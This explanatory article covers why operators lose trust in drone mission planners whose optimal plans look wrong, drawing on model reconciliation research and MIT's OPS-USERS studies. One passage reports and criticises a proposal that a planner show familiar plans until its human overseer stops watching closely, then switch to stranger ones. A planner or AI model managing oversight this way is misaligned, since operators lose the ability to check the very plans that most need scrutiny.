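# Operator trust in opaque mission planners: why optimal plans that look illogical lose trust

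## What a mission planner does and what it means to trust one

A mission planner is software that assigns tasks to unmanned vehicles, schedules those tasks and computes the vehicles' paths. The vehicles may be aircraft, boats or ground robots. A human operator, who may be in charge of several vehicles at once, watches the mission and approves, changes or rejects what the planner proposes. Researchers call this work supervisory control. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), by Cummings and Mitchell, describes it as monitoring a complex system and occasionally stepping in through an automated intermediary.

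Much of the appeal of mission planners is that they could reduce staffing. Even the smallest military drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Police forces and armies would like one person to control several drones instead. In September 2025 the drone maker Skydio announced that the US aviation regulator would let a single Las Vegas police pilot oversee up to four of its drones, and more than a dozen other agencies have since received similar approvals (*The BVLOS revolution continues*). The US military is running a prize competition worth up to $100 million for software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of vehicles that were not built to work together, ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports. The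 Defense Innovation Unit, which helps run the competition, wants operators to state the effects they want, the limits, the timing and the priorities in plain language, and the software to work out everything else.

### Who decides what

Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in the air. The next loop handles navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and avoiding no-fly zones, and the one around that manages the mission and its sensors. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. Flying one aircraft by hand leaves a person little attention for anything else, so nobody can supervise four until the innermost loop is automated. A mission planner also automates navigation and part of mission management.

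How much of the mission a planner takes over depends on its design. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes a reconnaissance mission in which one operator and a planner look for an unknown number of moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. The operator decides where to search and which tasks belong in the plan, identifies targets from images and approves any use of weapons. The planner works out which vehicle does each task, and when. It needs the operator's approval to change the overall plan, but the operator cannot steer an individual vehicle or switch the planner off. An operator who distrusts the planner can therefore only keep adjusting the plan or asking for a new one.

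The planner solves two problems. Task allocation determines which vehicle does which task, and adding times produces a schedule. Path planning finds a route between places that avoids obstacles. The two problems are linked because choosing which drone should take a target requires estimating how long each drone would need to get there, which depends on the route.

People do not do this by hand because there are too many possible plans. If ten tasks are divided among four vehicles, and each vehicle gets an ordered list that may be empty, there are slightly more than a billion ways to write the lists. With fifteen tasks there are about a million times as many, and neither count includes the choice of routes. Clare classes the problem as NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method always finds the best answer without the computing time becoming unmanageable as the problem grows. The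 planner also has to produce a new plan within seconds, because targets move and vehicles break down.

Planners look for good plans rather than the best possible ones. In one approach, each vehicle computes its own best plan from information the vehicles share. This is quick and does not depend on a central computer that might fail. However, Clare points out that the plans may be slightly worse than optimal and that the vehicles' combined behavior can be hard to predict.

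### What "optimal" means

A planner chooses between plans by scoring them with a formula called the objective function, which might, for example, reward searching more ground. Every acceptable plan must also meet certain conditions, called constraints, such as returning to base before the fuel runs out. The planner can trade one part of the objective function against another, but it cannot accept a plan that breaks a constraint, however much ground that plan would search.

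Suppose a planner scores plans by the area they search, in square kilometers, minus 0.2 for every liter of fuel. Plan A searches 40 square kilometers on 30 liters and scores 34. Plan B searches 36 on 20 liters and scores 32, so plan A is optimal. If the weight on fuel rises to 0.5 per liter, plan A drops to 25 and plan B to 26, so plan B becomes optimal, although nothing about the vehicles or the terrain has changed. Someone picked the weight, probably months before the mission and possibly without giving that mission much thought.

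"Optimal" means optimal under the planner's objective function and constraints. Clare doubts that a single fixed formula can capture what is best in an uncertain, fast-changing mission. The operator's priorities may change mid-mission while the formula stays the same, and an operator under pressure may prefer a workable plan now to a better one later.

The software may also have failed to find the best-scoring plan. In one version of the simulation that Cummings and Mitchell built, a scheduling aid looked for moments when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested moving one of the attacks to another time. The suggestion was sound for that drone and that conflict, but the algorithm never considered the schedule as a whole. The change could therefore create another conflict later, so an operator who rejected it might well have been right.

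The larger weakness is brittleness. A planner can account only for the variables, goals and constraints its designers thought important enough to encode. If it has no variable for weather, it will keep producing high-scoring plans that send aircraft into a storm. A 2011 US Department of Defense roadmap, quoted by Clare, gave a similar warning that algorithms that excel at finding optimal solutions to specific problems "may fail, and fail badly" in situations nobody programmed them for. The operator is there partly to catch such cases, but also works from a simplified picture of the mission, which may differ from both the designer's picture and the actual situation.

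### Trust, reliance and results

Much of this field uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which calls it the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a mission planner, trust is the operator's belief that the planner will serve the mission, which the operator needs because they cannot check everything.

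Reliance is what the operator then does with the planner's output. Lee and See put several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a planner but have no time to set it up, or may distrust it but approve its plan anyway because two other alarms are going off.

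Acceptance is narrower than reliance and means only that the operator approved a particular plan. Performance is how the mission turned out, which depends on the planner, the operator's changes and, to some extent, luck.

*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) gives an example that helps distinguish an operator's trust from the operator's decision and its outcome. An unmanned ground vehicle is trying to escape a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle chooses its route, but can question the system, make it more aggressive or more cautious, and approve or reject its plan. If the operator approves the plan and the vehicle escapes, the operator may have acted out of trust or because of a deadline, and the vehicle may have escaped because the plan was good or because the pursuer took a wrong turn. A researcher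 who recorded only the approval and the escape would know very little about the operator's trust.

Studies do mix up trust and dependence, which matters because the two are only weakly related on average. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they depended on the automation. The average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, and the 0.71 came from a study of six people that also produced a −0.16. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also reported that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

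Most of these correlations concern people agreeing with an aid's advice or alarms, which is simpler than approving a plan for a whole team of vehicles. They also compare one person with another, so a given operator who loses trust halfway through a mission could still start rejecting plans. But the figures do rule out treating a trust score as a stand-in for behavior, or the reverse.

### Too much trust and too little

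Operators can trust a planner too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures their usual names in 1997: misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See tie both to calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Calibrated trust is higher where the planner performs better. Trust that exceeds the planner's abilities can lead to misuse, and too little trust can lead to disuse.

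Lee and See give examples of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Diagnosis is harder with planners because the same planner can be excellent at one thing and poor at another. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that follows such differences between functions and over time. An operator might sensibly trust a planner's routes all day but stop trusting its choice of targets as soon as headquarters changes the priorities. Rejecting a plan then would not be disuse, even if the plan had the best possible score, because the score would be based on outdated priorities. To call a rejection disuse, one needs evidence beyond the planner's own score that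 the rejected plan would have served the mission better than what the operator did instead.

Lee and See list three kinds of information that support trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and when those algorithms seem suited to the situation. The operator of an opaque planner can see its output but cannot inspect its reasons, and so has almost no information about process. That leaves the planner's track record and how the plan looks on the screen, and an operator who is new to the system has no track record to go on either.

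### How researchers measure trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty ways of measuring trust. The most cited questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Some items cover trust (is the system reliable?) and others cover distrust (is it deceptive?). People usually fill it in after a mission or a block of trials. Kohn and colleagues report that later work found it less sensitive than other scales and biased toward positive answers, so it could miss a modest loss of trust caused by a few strange plans.

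Muir and Moray used a simpler measure in 1996. People rated their trust on a 100-point scale and also rated how confident they were in that rating. Many later researchers kept only the trust rating. A single number is quick to collect, but researchers can't tell from it whether the operator doubts the planner's competence or its fit with the mission.

Any questionnaire at the end of a mission also depends on memory. An operator whose trust collapsed in the fifth minute and recovered by the twentieth may report a level in between, or may have forgotten the drop. Ratings during the mission can catch it, but each one interrupts the work. In the least demanding version that Kohn and colleagues describe, operators report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer.

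Software can measure acceptance rates without interrupting operators by logging each approval and rejection, but the rates are hard to interpret. Operators may approve plans because they are too busy to check them, and those who see a high risk may prefer their own judgment regardless of how much they trust the planner. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* also notes that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system even if only one of them finds it trustworthy.

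Interface design also affects whether accepting a plan indicates trust. In the most automated version of the Cummings and Mitchell simulation, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator used a veto, which became available up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators who worked this way showed signs of automation bias, the habit of going along with a computer without looking for evidence against it. A high acceptance rate in such a system may mostly reflect inattention. Mission results are an even weaker guide to trust. Kohn and colleagues allow them as a substitute for trust only in tightly controlled experiments where the automation is always right, conditions that don't fit mission planners well.

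A familiar complaint about planners is that operators lose trust in good plans because the plans look wrong to them. Testing this requires showing that the plan was good for the mission as well as by the planner's formula, that the operator found it odd, and that trust fell for that reason rather than because the workload was too high or the software too slow. A negative comment or a rejected plan is not enough evidence on its own.

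## Why an optimal plan can look wrong

A planner and its operator can disagree about a plan without either making a mistake, because they may be solving different problems. Starting around 2016, researchers at Arizona State University developed this idea into a formal theory. They wrote mostly about robots and the people who watch them, but their definitions apply equally well to mission planners.

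### Two models of the same mission

In this theory, a model is everything that goes into judging a plan: the starting situation, the goal, the available actions, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. The planner computes its plan from the model M^R, where R stands for robot. The human operator judges the plan by another model, M^R_h, which is what they believe about the vehicles, the constraints and the goal.

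The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan reaches the goal, and infinity if it doesn't. The optimal plan has the lowest cost. (Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a score with the sign reversed.) Because the cost depends on the model, a plan can be optimal in M^R and a poor choice in M^R_h.

Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, measure how far a plan meets the operator's expectations with an explicability score:

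EX(π) = −δ(π^E, π)

Here π^E is the plan the operator expects and δ is the distance between two plans. A score of zero means that the operator got exactly the expected plan, and lower scores mean stranger plans. δ is often how much more the proposed plan costs than the best plan, with both costs calculated using the operator's model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, also allow for an operator who would be happy with any of several plans, and they then measure the distance to the nearest one.

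The score depends on how the distance δ is defined. If δ is extra cost, a plan that sends every vehicle somewhere unexpected still gets a perfect score as long as the operator sees no extra cost, even though the plan might startle a real operator.

### Two drones and two targets

Suppose two drones, A and B, have to visit two targets, T1 and T2. Each drone visits one target and then returns to base. The planner minimizes the total distance flown to the targets, provided both drones make it back to base.

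| Assignment | To target (km) | Back to base (km) | Whole trip (km) | Drone's range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to T1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| B to T2 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| A to T2 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 80 |
| B to T1 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 50 |

The planner sends drone A to T2 and drone B to T1, for a total of 55 km. This looks wrong on a map because A is close to T1 and B is close to T2, and sending each drone to its nearer target would take only 25 km. But B would need 60 km to reach T2 and get home, and its range is 50 km. With the planner's assignment, both drones get home with 5 km to spare, and no other assignment brings both of them back.

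Now suppose the operator assumes that B has the same 80 km range as A. In the operator's model, the obvious plan costs 25 and the swap costs 55, so the swap has an explicability score of −30. (The flights home add 65 km to either plan, so counting them doesn't change the score.) In the planner's model, the obvious plan has infinite cost. The operator sees only each drone heading for the farther target, at more than twice the distance, and might naturally conclude that the software is broken.

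An operator who overrides the planner won't see the mistake straight away. Both drones reach their targets after shorter flights than the planner proposed, and the mission seems to be going well until drone B runs out of fuel 10 km from base.

### Changing the plan or explaining it

A planner can close the gap between its plan and the operator's expectations in two ways. It can choose a more explicable plan, one that it can carry out and that is closer to what the operator expects, but that is not optimal. Or it can keep the optimal plan and give the operator enough information to make sense of it.

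The first remedy fails for the two drones because the only plan the operator expects would lose one of them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati point out that, more generally, plans that fit the human's model may be impossible or require far too many resources, so a planner can use that model as a guide but cannot always follow it.

The second remedy only requires telling the operator that B's range is 50 km. Once the operator knows this, the obvious plan is impossible in the operator's model too, and the swap is the best plan left. The swap's explicability score rises from −30 to zero, although the plan itself has not changed.

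Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) named this process in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They argued that earlier systems explained plans in terms of the planner's own model, which helps an expert debugging the software but not someone whose model of the task differs from the planner's. In model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so the human can no longer point to a better one. The shortest complete explanation is called a minimally complete explanation.

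One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this asks it to carry a block across a room and expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down. The robot's plan also includes tucking its arm, which looks like wasted effort. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The person doesn't need to hear about the torso, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

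To find such an explanation, the software starts from the human's model and changes one item at a time to match the planner's model. After each change, it works out the best plan in the new model and checks whether the planner's plan is as good. It tries small sets of changes before large ones, so the first set that works is the smallest.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems, simulating the human's model by randomly deleting parts of the planner's model. In the block-stacking and planetary rover problems, the two models differed in ten places, and the shortest explanation had to cover one to three of them. In the logistics problem, the models differed in five places, and the shortest explanation had to cover four or all five. Short explanations are therefore not guaranteed, and assigning drones to targets is arguably closer to logistics than to stacking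 blocks or driving a rover.

Computing time was also a problem. In another test on the blocks problem, a search over three differences took 2 to 19 seconds, but a search over ten took almost two hours in the worst cases. That is too long for a planner that has to revise its plan every few seconds, although the researchers also proposed a faster, approximate version.

People do seem to explain plans in this way when they have a reason to be brief. In a follow-up to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 volunteers to explain a route to a teammate with an outdated map. Volunteers who could write as much as they liked mostly corrected every error on the map, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

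In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 people written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher without the cups because it can't open the door with its hands full. With each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant wanted an explanation roughly tripled. Participants rated the key facts behind the action at 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, a full list of the robot's current beliefs at 3.9 and a statement of its overall goal at 1.6. Participants were reacting to imagined scenes, and the survey did not measure trust, but the results favor a few relevant facts over a full list of beliefs or a statement of the goal.

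### Paying for explicability

A planner can also combine the two remedies. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, proposed choosing the plan π and explanation ε that minimize

|ε| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*)

where |ε| is the number of facts disclosed and C* is the cost of the planner's optimal plan. The plan must also be optimal in the operator's model after the explanation. If α is large, the planner keeps its efficient plan and explains it. If α is small, it does what the operator expects and says little, which could make sense for a robot with a poor radio link.

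The 2018 follow-up measured this trade-off in a simulated search-and-rescue building. On average, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact. The expected plans, which matched the human's outdated map, needed no explanation but cost 16, almost three times as much as the optimal plans. With these averages, the formula favors the expected plan when α is below about 0.13, the compromise up to 0.5 and the optimal plan above that. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from partly different sets of maps.

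Someone still has to choose α, as with the weight on fuel. One value may not suit everyone, since the study's participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much quicker to ask for explanations than the other.

### What model reconciliation takes for granted

The theory assumes that the planner has an accurate copy of the operator's model, but it almost never does. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) call this assumption unrealistic for assistive robotics, because users won't tell a robot everything they believe. An error in the copy can make the explanation fail. If the operator of the two drones also believed that A's range was only 60 km, learning B's range would make both plans look impossible, since A needs 75 km for the swap. The operator would have to learn both ranges.

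One way to avoid this is to let the operator ask about the plan. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for teams of robots in which the operator can ask why a given robot did not get a given task. The software builds the alternative the operator has in mind, checks whether it is feasible, and reports either what rules it out or how it compares with the original plan. An operator who asks why B isn't going to T2 would learn that B couldn't get home. The question shows which part of the operator's model matters, so the planner doesn't have to infer it.

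A short explanation can also fail when the person later learns more. Suppose someone watching Fetch finds out that the robot must lower its torso before moving, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm does this. The plan now appears to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues defined a longer kind of explanation, called minimally monotonic, that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the planner's model. For Fetch, it states that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This kind would probably be better for an operator who works with the same planner for months.

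Finally, the definition requires a plan that is optimal in the planner's model, but mission planners often produce plans that are good without being optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all, and notes that for systems that mix continuous quantities with discrete steps, no algorithm can always find the optimal plan. An operator who asks whether there is a better plan may learn only that the software hasn't found one. Selective disclosure could even make a mediocre plan look optimal. If the planner had overlooked a well-fueled third drone next to T2, telling the operator about B's range would make the swap look like the best option when it wasn't.

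### Where the models diverge

Hidden constraints, such as B's range or a safety rule the operator has never heard of, are the simplest source of mismatch. This kind of mismatch is also the easiest to fix, because an operator who learns the constraint has little reason left to dispute the plan.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when the planner and the operator weigh goals differently. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences and optimization criteria can count as part of the model, so in principle model reconciliation covers them. But an operator who learns how heavily the planner weighs fuel may understand the plan and still have good reason to reject it, because that weight doesn't suit the current mission.

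The planner and the operator may also look ahead by different amounts. The obvious plan for the two drones would be optimal if the mission ended at the targets. It fails only because of the flight home. Here the operator's horizon is too short, but the planner's could be too. A planner that optimized only the next ten minutes might choose the obvious plan, and an experienced operator would be right to object.

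A plan that is best for the whole team can look odd to anyone who checks it one vehicle at a time. Suppose drone C is 5 km from one target and 6 km from another, while drone D is 7 km from the first and 30 km from the second. If C goes to the first target, D has to fly 30 km to the second, for a total of 35 km. Sending C to the second target and D to the first takes only 13 km in total. But an operator watching only the first target sees the planner send D even though C is closer.

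*Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a similar problem in human teams. When software assigns tasks to a team, its members may find the result unfair because they don't know how much of a burden the tasks would be for their teammates or how the software measures the team's performance. Fairness isn't an issue for drones, but their operator can have the same gaps in knowledge.

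Frequent replanning can also make optimal plans look wrong, because an operator who has approved one plan expects the drones to follow it. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, observe that people may ask a robot to justify itself because they don't know how its planner works or because its plan has changed. If two assignments are almost tied, small changes in the wind can make the drones switch targets and then switch back within a minute. Each plan may have been optimal when the software computed it, but the switching looks pointless. It may actually be pointless if the planner's formula leaves out the time and energy needed to turn around.

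Even an operator with a perfect model would sometimes be surprised, because people can't search through a billion possible plans. The definition of a minimally complete explanation assumes that the human can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. The 2018 follow-up gives some reason to doubt this, because participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was already optimal on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to people not being optimal planners. When operators can't work out the best plan themselves, more facts about the vehicles won't help much, but a direct comparison with their preferred plan might.

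### When losing trust is reasonable

It is often reasonable for an operator to lose trust in an optimal plan. The operator can see that the plan is surprising but not that it is optimal, and a surprising plan is some evidence that the planner is faulty.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) models a human observer who has one or more ideas about how a robot works, plus a catch-all hypothesis that it works in some way the observer hasn't thought of. Under the catch-all, every behavior has the same small probability. When the robot does something the observer's own ideas make very unlikely, the observer's belief shifts to the catch-all.

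How unlikely a plan seems depends on its cost and on the alternatives. In one version of their model, the probability of a plan is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where a larger β means that the observer expects fewer high-cost choices. If β is 0.05 per kilometer, an operator who thinks the two drones have only the 25 km plan and the 55 km plan to choose from would give the swap a probability of about 18%. If there seemed to be three different 25 km plans, the probability would drop to about 7%, because the operator would see three plans that looked better than the swap instead of one.

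The effect on trust takes only a little arithmetic. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose an operator is 90% confident that a planner is sound. A sound planner produces a surprising plan 20% of the time, because the operator doesn't know all the constraints, and a faulty one does so 60% of the time. After one surprising plan, the probability that the planner is sound is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

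A second, independent surprise lowers it to 0.5. Both plans may have been optimal, and the operator has reasoned correctly.

A sound planner produces unsurprising plans 80% of the time and a faulty one 40% of the time, so each unsurprising plan doubles the odds that the planner is sound. Each surprising plan cuts those odds to a third of what they were, so two unsurprising plans more than offset one surprising plan. Over a long run, an operator who reasons like this will come to trust a sound planner, but a chance run of surprising plans in the first few missions could make the operator give up on it before then.

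If the planner swaps the drones on Monday because of B's range and again on Tuesday for the same reason, the second swap is hardly independent evidence. An operator who doesn't know about the range can't tell this and may count one hidden fact as two separate signs of a fault.

Suppose the operator learns the constraints, so that a sound planner is surprising only 5% of the time, while a faulty one still surprises 60% of the time. Surprises are now less than half as common, but a single one lowers the operator's trust from 0.9 to 0.43, a bigger drop than two surprises caused before. The bigger drop is appropriate, because a strange plan that no known constraint explains is more likely to be a fault. Better-informed operators should therefore lose trust less often, but they may lose more of it each time.

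An operator who is only 43% sure that the planner is sound still shouldn't override the plan without asking whether the alternative is any better. For the two drones, the swap adds 30 km of flying if the planner is wrong, but the obvious plan loses a drone if the planner is right. It therefore makes sense to follow the planner despite the doubt, though checking B's fuel would be better still.

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could manage trust deliberately by following expected but less efficient plans while trust is low, then switching to more efficient, stranger ones once the human trusts it enough to stop watching closely. This could prevent a lot of needless intervention. But an expected plan is good evidence of a sound planner only if a faulty planner is less likely to produce it. A planner that picks plans because they look right would earn trust for how its plans look, and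 the operator would then rely on that trust for the stranger plans, which most need checking.

### Other explanations for lost trust

Besides model mismatch, another possible reason operators turn against a planner is that they are less forgiving of software than of people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people earned money for accurate predictions, such as how well business students would do. Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

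In those studies, participants learned the true outcome and could see that the forecast was wrong. An operator looking at a strange plan can only suspect an error. But if the operator takes the plan for a mistake, the two effects could add up, because the mismatch would create an apparent error and the aversion would increase the loss of trust that follows. One could separate the effects by showing operators the same odd plan and telling half of them that an experienced dispatcher drew it up. If only the mismatch matters, both groups should find the plan equally odd.

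A general dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain this loss of trust. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. It found earlier research to be mixed. People relied on friends over software for book, movie and joke recommendations, but other studies did not show the same mistrust.

Operators may also reject plans because they want some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a math test, with the option of using a statistical model. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose it, and 73% did when they could overrule half the forecasts. The model was equally good and opaque in each case. Mismatch can't explain this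 difference, because participants chose before seeing any of the model's forecasts.

This suggests that letting operators edit plans could raise acceptance even if they understood the plans no better. But a small edit to a plan, such as swapping two targets, can lose a drone, whereas moving a forecast by a few points changes its accuracy only slightly. The software would therefore have to check each edit against the constraints.

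The planner may also be wrong, and the operator may have noticed. Schneider and colleagues allow for errors in the information people give the planner, such as an incorrect robot speed. Suppose B's range is really 80 km but someone typed 50. The swap is still optimal in M^R, but it wastes 30 km, and an operator who finds it absurd is right. Telling this operator that B's range is 50 km would not and should not restore trust in the plan, but it would show where the error is.

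Besch and colleagues designed their wheelchair-mounted robot arm for cases like this. If the robot can't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as open, the user can say that it is closed, and the software corrects the robot's model instead of the user's.

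## Simulated missions: when overriding the planner helps

Researchers can test whether operators improve on a planner or hinder it by comparing missions in which people change the plans with missions in which someone accepts every plan. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran such a comparison and published it with several related studies between 2010 and 2012.

### The OPS-USERS testbed

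The group used a simulator called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), which also runs the reconnaissance mission that Clare describes. A UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any kind. Operators have also used the same displays to control small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a mission with four vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones, as in Clare's account.

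A vehicle tracks a target by observing it, leaving to do something else and coming back later. The software schedules the return visit according to how quickly the target's position becomes uncertain. If no vehicle returns in time, the target counts as lost and the team has to find it again. The software also handles refueling, and may send a vehicle home early if that lets it finish more tasks on time. An operator who doesn't know this could easily think the early trip is a mistake.

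To track undiscovered targets, the software divides the map into cells and gives each one a probability of containing a target. When a vehicle observes a fraction f of a cell, the cell's probability p drops to p × (1 − f). If a cell has a 40% chance of containing a target and a drone sees three-quarters of it without finding one, the chance falls to 10%. Because targets move, probability then spreads back in from neighboring cells, so searched ground gradually becomes worth searching again.

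### How the vehicles divide the tasks

The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves with the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. It works like an auction without an auctioneer and alternates between two phases.

In the bidding phase, each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. It calculates how much each available task would add to its own plan's score, takes the task that adds the most, and repeats until it can't take any more. Its bid for each task is the amount that task added.

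In the consensus phase, the vehicles exchange bids and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also gives up every task it added after that one, because it valued those later tasks on the assumption that it would also do the lost one (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011, *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*). The vehicle then rebuilds its list, and the auction continues until no more tasks change hands.

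In OPS-USERS, four vehicles could divide ten tasks by auction in less than a second. To settle who gets a task, they only have to share their bids, not their positions or routes. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about scoring, the auction always ends without two vehicles holding the same task. It does not always find the best plan. Johnson and colleagues report that its plans are guaranteed to reach at least 50% of the best possible score, and in practice reach about 93%.

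Drones C and D from the earlier example show how the auction can fall short. C is 5 km from the first target and 6 km from the second, while D is 7 km from the first and 30 km from the second. Suppose each drone can take one target and scores 40 points minus the distance in kilometers. Both drones bid on the first target, C with 35 points and D with 33. C wins, so D takes the second target and scores only 10, for a team total of 45. Sending C to the second target and D to the first would have scored 67. The auction's total is about two-thirds of the best possible score, which is within its guarantee. An operator watching the first target might not notice anything wrong, because the nearer drone is going there.

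*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) points out that even the 50% guarantee holds only if adding other tasks to the plan never makes a task more valuable, and that many realistic problems break this rule. For example, keeping a hostile target in view may be worth more if an armed drone is already on its way.

Newer methods can also beat CBBA. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), vehicles bid on groups of neighboring tasks instead of single ones, and their plans came a median of 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the optimum than CBBA's. The paper attributes CBBA's shortfall to valuing each task separately instead of as part of a whole route.

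### Searching four waypoints ahead

CBBA assigns tasks to vehicles, and the software plans the routes separately. A vehicle takes the quickest route to its next task unless it has time to spare, which it can use to search for new targets. Once a second, the software compares the paths the vehicle could take over its next four waypoints and picks the one with the highest total chance of revealing a target. It doesn't count cells that another vehicle is already due to observe.

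The software stops at four waypoints because the number of paths grows exponentially. If a vehicle could go in three directions at each waypoint, there would be 81 paths of four waypoints and more than half a million paths of twelve.

Anything beyond the fourth waypoint doesn't affect the choice of path, however likely it is to hide targets. A drone may therefore keep searching nearby ground that is unlikely to hold targets while a large unsearched area lies just beyond that limit. Each path may be the best over four waypoints, but an operator who thinks the search is shortsighted is right. Cummings and colleagues call this behavior myopic, and they designed the system so that operators could correct it.

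### What the operator can change

An operator who doesn't like where the vehicles are searching can create a search task by right-clicking on the map and setting a priority and a time window. The vehicles then bid on it like any other task.

The operator approves only the set of tasks in a new plan. The vehicles still assign those tasks among themselves and can later swap them without the operator's approval.

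When the software finds a plan that it predicts will score at least 10% better than the current one, a button turns green. Pressing it opens a tool that compares the current plan, the proposed plan and a working copy that the operator can edit. The tool shows each plan as a shape. The more ground the plan would search and the more tasks it includes at each priority level, the more color fills the shape.

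To ask a "what if" question, the operator drags a task that the plan has left out into the working copy. The software tries to build a plan that includes it and removes the task again if it can't. Cummings and colleagues describe the same response whether the cause is a lack of time, a lack of fuel or a conflict with more important tasks. The operator therefore learns that the task doesn't fit, but not why. In terms of model reconciliation, they know their model is wrong but don't get the fact that would correct it.

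### Nine operators and an obedient baseline

Cummings and colleagues gave 31 people about half an hour of training and then three ten-minute missions each. The planner prompted the operator to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The planner could usually produce a plan it scored as better every 10 seconds, so the researchers held new plans back until the next prompt.

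Only nine of the 31 participants consistently looked at new plans when prompted. The researchers called these nine "consenters" because they followed the timing of the prompts, but they still changed about 30% of the plans.

One other operator flew 27 missions as an obedient baseline, nine at each prompt interval. This operator responded to every prompt, accepted every plan and created search tasks only when told to.

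| Measure | The nine operators compared with the obedient baseline |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompt interval |
| Time targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

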